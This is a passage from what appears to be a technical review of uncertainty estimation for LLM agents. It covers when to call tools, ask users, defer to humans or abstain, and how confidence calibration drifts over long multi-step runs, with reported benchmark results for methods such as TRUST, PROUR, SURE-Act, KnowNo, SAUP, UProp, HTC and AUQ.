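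$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/0.1}},\qquad R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{answer}}+w\,R_{\text{decision}}$$

*R*_decision is 3 for the right action, 2 for a related one and 1 for any other. Answering directly when a tool is needed counts as related, so it scores 2. If the wrong decisions' perplexity is 0.1 higher, *w* is 0.73 and the reward for the right action is 1.46 more than for an unrelated one. If it is 0.1 lower, *w* is 0.27 and the difference is only 0.54.

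It isn't obvious why this should keep right and wrong decisions apart. All the responses in a group share the same *w*, and the decision counts for less when the model is confidently wrong. The measured effect was large, though. Training with the weight brought the overlap back to 35.3%, and removing the weight removed most of the gain in accuracy on When2Call, a benchmark of these four-way decisions:

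| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported tool calls | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| Same reward without the weight | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

Compared with the unweighted reward, TRUST greatly reduced false direct answers but tripled unsupported tool calls. Zhou and colleagues add the two rates together and report that the total fell from 30.5% to 22.9%, which treats both errors as equally serious. The trade is good if an unsupported call only wastes a search, but not if it sends a payment.

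TRUST also helped on longer tasks. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in conversations, the model scored 52.9% before training, 39.4% after training with the unweighted reward, and 56.4% after training with TRUST. TRUST uses uncertainty only during training, so at run time the model chooses an action without a threshold that developers could adjust when costs change.

### Confidence before and after a call

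A tool call also changes the model's confidence in its final answer, and the direction seems to depend on the tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked Qwen2.5-3B for its confidence without a tool, with a tool it was only prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. To compare like with like, they averaged the stated confidence over questions that all three versions got wrong:

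| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers and running code made it less confident, though its confidence was far too high in every case. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools differ because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as evidence that the answer is right. They didn't test this explanation, and they tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the type of question could explain part of the difference.

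Lin and colleagues instead describe this finding as a difference between confidence that a call is needed and confidence in the final answer, and the errors in the two can go in opposite directions. Xuan and colleagues measured only confidence in the final answer. The distinction is still useful because the two estimates control different decisions. An agent might overestimate its need to search, look up facts it could have recalled, and then trust its final answer too much. Lowering all its confidence scores would reduce the second error but could make the first worse, since doubt about its memory would trigger more searches. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the two estimates separately and giving each its own threshold.

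Training can reduce overconfidence after a search. Xuan and colleagues rewarded right answers more when the stated confidence *s* was high and penalized confident wrong ones:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\left[1-(1-s)^2\right] & \text{if right}\\ -\beta_2 s^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

The parameters β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. A simpler reward, which subtracted the squared gap between confidence and correctness, gave 0 to any answer with zero confidence, whether right or wrong. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the simpler reward had a low ECE of 0.091, but its accuracy was only 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary search training. The new reward gave 45.5% accuracy and lowered ECE from 0.528 to 0.303, which is still twice the error in the threshold example.

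### When the tool is wrong

A model's token probabilities don't show whether its sources are true, even if it reads them perfectly. Suppose a search returns a page with the wrong founding date for a company. The model copies the date with 98% probability because the page states it clearly, and ten more samples with the same page will probably give the same date. Token probability and agreement between samples measure how strongly the page determines the answer. If pages of this kind are right only 70% of the time, answers copied from them will be right about 70% of the time.

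As Lin and colleagues point out, uncertainty about a tool's results lies outside the model, so an ensemble of models that read the same page doesn't remove it. Calibration on answers written with the tool can capture the tool's average error rate but can't identify which results are wrong. The agent can also cause the error itself. If it requests a forecast for the wrong Paris, the weather service returns a valid forecast with no error message, and later steps may rely on it.

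A system therefore needs separate estimates for the evidence. CONFLARE, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues review, uses conformal prediction to set how closely a passage must match the question to be kept. If new questions resemble the calibration set, this cut-off keeps supporting evidence with at least a chosen probability, but other passages that pass may be false. Other methods check whether the passages are enough to support an answer, search again if the passages look unreliable, or compare the results of reworded queries. Comparing those results can reveal a bad search, but not a mistake that every source has copied.

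Conflicting evidence needs a different response from missing evidence. Another search may supply a fact the model lacks, but if the date in its memory differs from the date on a page, the system needs to compare the sources or pass the question to a person. Shin and colleagues, as described by Lin and colleagues, estimate missing and conflicting evidence separately. Some standard uncertainty estimates don't rise when the evidence contradicts the answer.

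A model's choice between conflicting sources is a poor guide to which one is right. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which models accepted coherent passages that contradicted what they had learned but, when shown both kinds, favoured passages that agreed with it. In biomedical questions, changing the order of the conflicting documents could change the answer.

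## Deciding when to ask, decline or hand over

An agent can't find out what a user meant by searching. If a customer asks an airline's agent for "a later flight", the agent can look up the ticket number and available seats in the booking system, but only the customer knows whether later the same day would do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, describe two ways to get such a request wrong. The agent may stall the conversation by asking for a ticket number it could have looked up, or it may look everything up but book the wrong flight because it never asks what "later" means.

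Missing facts are much more common than unclear wishes, at least in customer service. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 events from τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations. About 89% concerned the state of the world, such as a booking or a company rule, and 11% concerned what the user wanted. An agent that questioned the customer whenever it was uncertain would therefore usually be asking the wrong party.

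Sometimes neither asking the user nor searching helps, because the user doesn't know the answer and no source has it. The agent then has to risk being wrong, decline, or pass the task to someone more likely to get it right.

### A separate estimate for the request

An agent may have low confidence in its next step because a shop lists forty similar shirts, or because the user never gave a size. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates these cases by prompting the agent for two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the agent's estimate that its next action will help, given its current understanding of the task. Request uncertainty, *u*, is 0 if the request specifies every relevant detail, 0.5 if it leaves at least one open, and 1 if critical details are missing. When *u* is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. The method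 needs one model call per step and no token probabilities, so it works with most commercial models.

To test it, Matsnev took tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and removed details from half of them. One kind of vague goal was "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about a vague task received the full goal and carried on. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of tasks the agent asked about that really were vague) with recall (the share of vague tasks it asked about):

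$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Averaged over five models, F1 on the household tasks was 0.68, 73% higher than with a prompt for a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks it was 0.455, also higher than with the single-score prompt.

When half the tasks are vague, an agent that always asks has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The method's F1 was barely higher than that on household tasks and clearly lower on shopping tasks. Its accuracy, which counts needless and missed questions as equally bad, averaged 68% on household tasks and 49% on shopping tasks, compared with 50% for random guessing.

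Models also behaved very differently at the same threshold. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only 48% of the vague household tasks, but 94% of the tasks it asked about were vague. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked for clarification on 93% of the vague tasks and also on about two-thirds of the clear ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but lowered GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

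Asking for more estimates may distract the agent from its task. Across all the benchmarks and models, the average success rate was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with Matsnev's method. Each average covers about 2,500 runs, so the gap could be due to chance. But in runs that failed only with the new method, Matsnev found agents that had argued at length about whether the goal was vague and then given little thought to the action.

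### Choosing between the user and the tools

PROUR, the method of Li and colleagues, calculates the two kinds of uncertainty from samples instead of asking the model to state them. At each step, a model makes five separate guesses at the user's goal. For each guess *k*, it then produces a probability distribution *p*ₖ over the agent's possible next actions. If p̄ is the average of the *K* distributions and *H* is entropy, then

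$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement between goals}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt within a goal}}$$

This is the ensemble formula with guesses about the user's goal in place of models, but Li and colleagues swap the labels. They call disagreement between the guesses aleatoric, because it comes from a vague request, and the remaining uncertainty epistemic.

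Suppose there are two equally likely goals, a flight later today and a flight next week. If each goal makes a different action certain, the total entropy is 1 bit and all of it is disagreement, so the agent should ask which goal is right. If the agent is evenly split between rebooking and refusing under both goals because it hasn't read the fare rules, the total is again 1 bit but none of it is disagreement, so the agent should check the rules. If both goals make the same next action certain, the agent can take it without asking.

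The rule is to ask the user if the disagreement exceeds 0.25, otherwise to check the facts if the remaining doubt exceeds 0.20, and otherwise to act. Asking comes first because the agent may not know what to look up until the goal is clear. Li and colleagues chose the two thresholds using 240 labelled steps from retail conversations, then tested the system on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent was Qwen3-8B, and the success rates below are averages of the two domains:

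| Method | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan, the best earlier method | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| PROUR, checks only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR, questions only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Prompted model chooses among the three | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Having both options clearly helped the agent. The evidence for the entropy calculation itself is weaker. PROUR solved only four more retail tasks than the version in which a prompted model made the choice, and on average less than one more airline task. The step counts also leave out the extra model calls that sample goals and actions.

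PROUR did carry over to a stronger agent with the thresholds unchanged. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

### Choosing the question

Once an agent has decided to ask, it needs a question whose answer will narrow down the possibilities. A standard measure for this is expected information gain. If θ is what the user wants and *A* is the still unknown answer to question *q*, the gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

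$$\text{gain}(q)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(\theta\mid q,A)\big]$$

Suppose a customer with four open orders writes "cancel my order", and each order is equally likely to be the one they mean. The entropy is 2 bits. "Did you place it this week?" splits the orders two and two, so either answer leaves 1 bit and the gain is 1 bit. "Is it the headphones?" identifies the order if the answer is yes, but that happens only a quarter of the time. Otherwise three orders remain, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits. The open question "Which order?" gains all 2 bits if the customer can answer it.

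*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024) is an early method that uses this measure with language models. It searches at run time instead of training a policy. The model generates several candidate questions, simulates possible answers and follow-up questions, and scores each branch of the resulting tree by information gain. It then asks the candidate question with the best expected score. The search looks several turns ahead but needs many model calls for each question.

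Li and colleagues train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write the questions directly. Its reward is the rise in the average log-probability ℓ of a target *Y* once the question *Q* and answer *A* are added to the conversation *h*:

$$R=\ell(Y\mid h,Q,A)-\ell(Y\mid h)$$

The target is the user's true goal for a question to the user, and the next action in a reference solution for a factual check. Training therefore requires tasks with known goals and solutions, though the trained model can be used without them. PROUR's success rate was 28.2% when the trained model wrote the questions, 22.5% when the same model wrote them without training, and 28.8% when the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them, also without training.

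Information gain measures how much the agent learns, which may differ from how much the answer helps. If the four orders were in one parcel that the shop could only cancel as a whole, the agent would still gain 2 bits by asking "Which order?", but the answer wouldn't change what it does. Lin and colleagues describe a rule under which the agent asks only if the gain exceeds the cost of the interaction. To apply it, a designer has to decide how many bits justify interrupting someone.

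### Comparing the results of each action

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, rank the available actions by their likely results without first identifying the source of the uncertainty. Their system, SURE-Act, chooses among asking the user, searching, making a change that the agent can undo, and making one that it can't. For each permitted action, a small trained model predicts the chance of success, the interaction cost *c*, and the chance of a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorization. The system picks the action with the highest value of

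$$Q=p_{\text{success}}-\lambda c-\eta\,p_{\text{critical}}$$

where λ and η set how much cost and critical errors matter. Suppose both are 1. If asking has a success chance of 0.80, a cost of 0.30 and an error risk of 0.02, it scores 0.48. If searching has 0.75, 0.10 and 0.02, it scores 0.63, so the agent searches even though asking is more likely to succeed.

The training data must include the outcomes of actions the agent didn't take, which ordinary logs don't record. Liu and colleagues saved the state of ToolSandbox at 1,036 decision points, forced each permitted action for one turn and then let the original agent finish the task, which gave them 3,115 outcomes. The resulting labels are noisy. When the researchers repeated the process, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points they could compare.

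Common uncertainty signals were poor at choosing actions in these records. Liu and colleagues compared 18 selection rules with a baseline of always taking the best single action for each set of tasks. Only three rules beat the baseline: SURE-Act by 0.009 on the *Q* scale, a threshold on stated confidence that accounted for costs by 0.002, and a rule that combined several signals by 0.002. Token entropy and agreement among samples did slightly worse than the baseline, and always asking the user did worse by 0.165.

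In live use, SURE-Act helped only when it intervened sparingly. When it chose the action at 93% of decision points, the agent's overall score fell by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that returns control to the original agent as soon as SURE-Act picks the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, SURE-Act intervened at 23% of decision points, and the score was 0.034 higher than the agent's alone. On new kinds of task, the gains were 0.022 to 0.058 across three sizes of agent, but for two of them the confidence interval included zero after accounting for similarity between tasks.

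Liu and colleagues couldn't show that SURE-Act's learned choices added anything, so a fixed schedule of interventions at about the same rate may have worked as well. SURE-Act also made more critical errors than the original agent in every live evaluation that counted them. It may therefore be a poor choice where the main concern is that the agent can't undo an action.

### Asking for help and handing over

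None of SURE-Act's four actions passes the task to a person. KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots, has the robot ask a person for help when it is unsure. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction keeps those that are probable enough. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks the person to choose if more than one does.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55, the metal one 0.40 and anything else 0.05. If calibration has set the cut-off at 0.15, both bowls are above it, so the robot asks which one to use. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, it would pick up the plastic bowl without asking.

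The prediction set has the usual conformal guarantee. It doesn't show whether the model was unsure about the request or about the world, but the same person can often help with both.

Without a rule for when to ask, decline or hand over, robots may act despite being uncertain. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents carried on when they were unsure what they saw or what was physically possible. A model may contain a useful uncertainty signal that isn't used to choose its actions.

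KnowNo's approach relies on the person knowing the answer. Learning to defer drops this assumption by estimating the expert's errors as well as the model's. The system hands over a case *x* when

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{model's loss}\mid x]>\mathbb{E}[\text{expert's loss}\mid x]+c_{\text{ask}}$$

where *c*_ask is the cost of consulting the expert. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and a consultation costs 0.05. On a rare disease, the model has a 40% chance of being wrong and the doctor 45%, so the model should answer despite its doubts. On a routine scan, the model has a 12% chance of being wrong and the doctor 2%, so the system should hand over. A rule that deferred whenever the model's confidence was below 80% would get both cases wrong.

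Learning this rule requires examples of the expert's decisions, including mistakes. Lin and colleagues cite a proof by Mozannar and Sontag that some common training objectives based on confidence can fail to find the best rule even with unlimited data. Treating "hand over" as one more possible answer during training avoids this problem.

An agent also has to hand over in time, because an expert can do little after an irreversible mistake. As one precaution, Lin and colleagues describe withholding whole classes of irreversible action in advance, based on their risk. This can limit the damage even if the agent's confidence in individual steps is unreliable.

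### Declining to answer

When no help is available, a model can still say that it doesn't know. R-Tuning, another method that Lin and colleagues review, trains a model to do this. It checks which training questions the model already answers correctly, then teaches the model to add that it is sure when answering those questions and unsure when answering the rest. The label for a question can therefore differ between models, which was not the case for the models that Qian and colleagues trained to use tools.

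The strongest current models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions launched in October 2026, measures what it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 57% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%.

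A model can guess less without losing accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested two OpenAI models at maximum effort on an older set of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% with no loss of accuracy.

But a low rate can also come from declining too much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the new questions, at 8%. On the older set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B.

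Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong and declined answers combined, is 50%. A more cautious version gets 30 right, gets 2 wrong and declines 68. Its hallucination rate is only 3%, but it also withholds half of the right answers the first version gave. The first version has the higher net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 40 compared with 28.

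The net score subtracts one point for each mistake, which suits a confidence threshold of 50%. For a medical service with a threshold of 90%, the exam rule described earlier would subtract nine points per mistake. The cautious version would then score 12 and the bolder one −120. Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29 per 100 questions, so it would need to decline much more often to be worth using in such a service.

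## Tracking uncertainty across long tasks and several agents

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take dozens of steps, and small risks add up. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time, a 50-step task 61% and a 100-step task 37%. Steps are rarely independent, though, and Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how inaccurate multiplying their probabilities can then be.

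Suppose a task has two steps and one fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.25 for the whole task. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the task never succeeds. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

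For any two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the missing information is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each have a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 when the correlation ρ between them is 0, and 0.855 when ρ is 0.5. For longer tasks, the chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. These conditional chances are hard to estimate, because the estimate for step 30 can only use runs that completed the first 29 steps without a mistake.

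All of this assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step. If an agent can repeat a failed search or undo a wrong edit, its task can succeed even though a step failed. One could instead count a step as successful whenever the task can still be completed afterwards. The multiplication then works by definition, but nobody can observe during the run whether a step was successful in this sense.

Multiplying the confidences an agent reports adds a second error. If an agent claims 0.95 for steps that succeed 90% of the time, then over 20 independent steps the product is 36%, but the true chance that all of them succeed is 12%. Overconfidence makes the product too high, while positive correlation between steps makes it too low. Lin and colleagues found both effects. In chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 on single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain.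 In ALFWorld, the simulated household, multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's actual step accuracies predicted that it would take 20 steps without a wrong one 49.0% of the time, but it did so 62.2% of the time.

Conformal guarantees also weaken over many steps. If each step has an error rate of at most 5%, the only general guarantee for 20 steps is that the chance of at least one error is at most 100%.

### Combining the steps into one score

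Several methods replace the product with a score for the whole run. SAUP, which Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SAUP*, gives each step *i* an uncertainty *U*ᵢ, based on the average log-probability of its tokens, and a weight *W*ᵢ for how much that step matters. It then takes a root mean square over the *N* steps:

$$U_{\text{run}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

Squaring gives a single very uncertain step more influence. For four steps with uncertainties 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.20 and the root mean square is 0.26. If the last step has a weight of 2, the root mean square rises to 0.51.

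The weights depend on how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly the agent's action fits the result it got back, both measured by a small language model. A hidden Markov model (a statistical model that infers unseen states from a series of observations) uses the sequence of these measurements to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off or far off. People have to label example runs to train the hidden Markov model.

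On StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B, SAUP separated right from wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.610 for the best single-step method. An unweighted root mean square reached only 0.629, so nearly all the gain came from the weights. But on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, the learned weights (0.778) did no better than a plain average (0.781), and simply giving later steps more weight reached 0.797.

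SAUP scores a run but doesn't use the score to change the agent's behavior, although the survey by Zhang and colleagues lists the way SAUP combines scores as a control mechanism.

UProp instead asks how much of a step's uncertainty comes from earlier choices. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the entropy of the decision *A*ₜ at step *t* into two parts:

$$H(A_t)=\underbrace{H(A_t\mid A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1})}_{\text{intrinsic}}+\underbrace{I(A_t;A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1})}_{\text{inherited}}$$

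The second term is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about this one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open file A or file B, and then always prints the file it opened. Once it has opened A, the printing step has an entropy of 0 bits, so a single-step estimate of its uncertainty is zero. But before the agent opened a file, it was equally likely to print either one, so the mutual information term adds 1 bit of uncertainty from the first step.

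Computing the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every possible path, so UProp estimates it from how much the candidate decisions at earlier steps differ. It samples ten runs, with ten candidates at each step, and assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations. Across five models, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771 on tasks in a Linux operating system and 0.628 on StrategyQA. The best alternative, which averaged single-step scores over the same samples, scored 0.748 and 0.593.

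A five-step task needs about 500 generations under these settings. Lin and colleagues also point out that an agent can't safely repeat a run that sends messages or deletes files. UProp is mainly a scoring method too, but Duan and colleagues used it to choose the least uncertain of ten generations, which raised the success rate on the Linux tasks. This selection changes which result the system returns but not what happens within a run.

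Holistic trajectory calibration (HTC) needs only one run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the token log-probabilities of the whole run. These cover how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its values at the start and end, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns the features **x** into a probability of success:

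$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

The weights **w** and the constant *b* are fitted to runs with known outcomes. A simple model suits the small number of labelled runs usually available. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks. The table compares the version that drops uninformative features with the probability of the last step's tokens after a standard recalibration. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

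| Test | ECE, last step | ECE, HTC | AUROC, last step | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

On HLE, HTC cut the calibration error almost to zero but hardly improved the ranking of runs. It had probably learned that most runs fail there, without getting much better at identifying which ones. HTC only scores runs, and in these tests it scored them after they had ended. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same features to unfinished runs.

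### Changing the run while it is under way

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) presents AUQ, a method that uses an agent's doubts to change what it does next. AUQ needs no training and has two parts. The first is a memory in which the agent records, at every step, its action, a confidence from 0 to 1 and an explanation of its doubts. These records stay in the agent's prompt, so a guess made at step 3 is still marked as a guess at step 10.

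The second part starts when confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1. Before acting, the agent produces three revised proposals that address the doubts it wrote down. Each distinct action *a* then gets the score

$$S(a)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k:\,a_k=a}c_k$$

where *c*ₖ is the confidence of proposal *k*. If two proposals choose the kitchen with confidences 0.7 and 0.6, and one chooses the bedroom with 0.95, the kitchen wins by 0.43 to 0.32. If the winning score is still below the threshold, an agent that had been working from only its last few steps loads its full history and tries again. Two agreeing proposals can score at most 0.67, so any disagreement among the three triggers this second attempt.

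The comparisons below use ReAct, a standard agent design that alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result:

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection without a confidence trigger | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Sampling several answers and voting | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| AUQ, memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| AUQ, reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
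| AUQ, both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the gain came from reflection. Ordinary sampling and voting also achieved more than half of the gain, so some of AUQ's benefit may come from generating more proposals. The main results don't include a version that reflects equally often at random steps, which would isolate the value of the confidence trigger.

Zhang and colleagues report that AUQ corrected 14.3% of ReAct's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. The difference equals the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld, so both figures appear to be percentages of all tasks, rather than of failures and successes separately. If so, AUQ corrected about 39% of the failures and turned about 6% of the successes into failures.

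Reflection can also raise confidence in a bad plan. It often raised confidence more in runs that went on to fail than in those that succeeded, partly because the successful runs started with high confidence. Since AUQ writes the new confidence into memory, later steps may then rely on a value that is too high.

### How confidence drifts during a run

A system that acts on uncertainty estimates during a run needs them to be reliable at each point. Lin and colleagues tested this with a ReAct agent based on Qwen2.5-32B. The agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, and at every step it stated the chance that its final answer would be right. This produced 954 checkpoints, each pairing a stated chance with whether the final answer was right.

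The gap between the agent's average stated chance of success and its actual success rate rose at every step, from −0.166 at step 1, where the agent was underconfident, to +0.320 at step 6, where it was overconfident. The expected calibration error over all checkpoints together was 0.125, which looks moderate and does not reflect this drift.

The agent's confidence barely changed over this period. The reported figures imply an average stated chance of about 49% at step 1 and 45% at step 6. The success rate was 66% for all runs but only 13% for the 15 runs that reached step 6. Most questions took three steps, and runs still going at step 6 usually failed, which the agent didn't take into account. Recalibrating all checkpoints together lowered the pooled error to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

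A model that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken had a pooled error of 0.046, lower than that of the agent's own estimate. It was slightly worse at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.562 compared with 0.591. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The running product of step confidences had an AUROC of 0.630, significantly higher than that of the step-count model.

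This comparison must use only the steps taken so far. When Lin and colleagues also gave the model each run's final length, its AUROC rose to 0.645, but nobody knows that length while the agent is still working. A score that partly measures run length can look predictive for the same reason.

They repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, and with two smaller models on ALFWorld, where runs could last 50 steps:

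| Model and task | Runs | Success | Pooled error | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Overconfidence grew towards the end in all four cases. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but worse calibrated.

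Stated confidence was more informative than the step count in some settings and less informative in others. Gemini's runs were so short and uniform that the step count ranked them no better than chance, and Gemini's stated confidence did significantly better. On ALFWorld, the step count was much more informative because failing runs tend to use all 50 steps. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for stated confidence. The 0.293 means that Llama usually stated higher confidence in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so relying on its stated confidence to monitor runs would have been worse than ignoring it.

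In the same ALFWorld runs, both models' confidence in their individual steps was too low throughout, even late in a run, when their confidence in the whole task was too high. As with tool calls, step and task estimates need separate calibration.

Lin and colleagues don't claim that these results hold for agents in general. The long runs come from one simulated environment and two fairly small models, and the step labels depend on how a planning program measures progress. Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 checkpoints. Lin and colleagues also discarded 96 of Llama's 512 planned runs because the planning program took too long. They didn't test SAUP, UProp or HTC, so it remains open whether those scores drift in the same way.

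### When stepping in helps

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure doesn't show whether the system should interrupt. What matters is the intervention advantage, an idea that Lin and colleagues credit to a separate 2026 paper by Zhang et al. For an intervention *i* after the history *h*ₜ, it is the expected result *U* of stepping in now minus the expected result of continuing:

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{do } i,\,h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},\,h_t]$$

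Suppose two runs each have a 60% chance of failing, success is worth 1, and interrupting a person carries a penalty of 0.1. In the first run, the agent has opened the wrong contract but not changed it. A person who steps in raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, an advantage of 0.50. In the second, the agent has already emailed the contract to the wrong company, and help raises the chance only from 40% to 42%, an advantage of 0.02. Only the first advantage exceeds the penalty, but any threshold on risk, such as the one in Chow's rule, would trigger an interruption in both runs or in neither.

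A warning therefore has to come early enough. In ALFWorld runs with an error, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% of the way through for Llama. Both models' confidence in that step averaged above 0.84. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, measured in steps still needed. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded.

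Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents spent too much of their step budget undoing the damage. That is plausible, but harder games could also cause more mistakes and more failures. The data don't show how many of these runs an early interruption would have saved.

AUQ's experiments show the same timing problem. On ALFWorld, the unmodified ReAct agent's confidence at its last step separated successful from failed runs very well (AUROC 0.913), but by then it was too late to change much. The agent's lowest confidence at any point in the run, which might have triggered help earlier, separated them less well (AUROC 0.667).

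Evidence that predicting failure improves results is still mixed. AUQ raised success rates, and choosing the least uncertain of several generations helped in the UProp tests. But in Chhikara's replay experiment, recalibrating confidence reduced the number of correct answers on MuSiQue. None of these experiments measured intervention advantage directly. That requires restarting the same run from the same point with and without the intervention. The forced actions that Liu and colleagues used to train SURE-Act come close to this comparison.

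A single score for a run also doesn't show where to intervene. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Donaldson and colleagues for agents that retrieve documents. The method links the signals from planning, evaluation and writing in a Bayesian network, a model of how an error in one stage affects the next. It gives a probability of failure for the whole run and for each stage, so the system could, for example, repeat the search and keep the plan.

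### Confidence and agreement among several agents

Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that when several agents work together, one may treat another's doubtful message as fact and set off a cascade of errors. Some systems therefore communicate the sender's confidence along with the message. DebUnc, as Lin and colleagues describe it, does this either in words or by changing how strongly the receiving model attends to the message.

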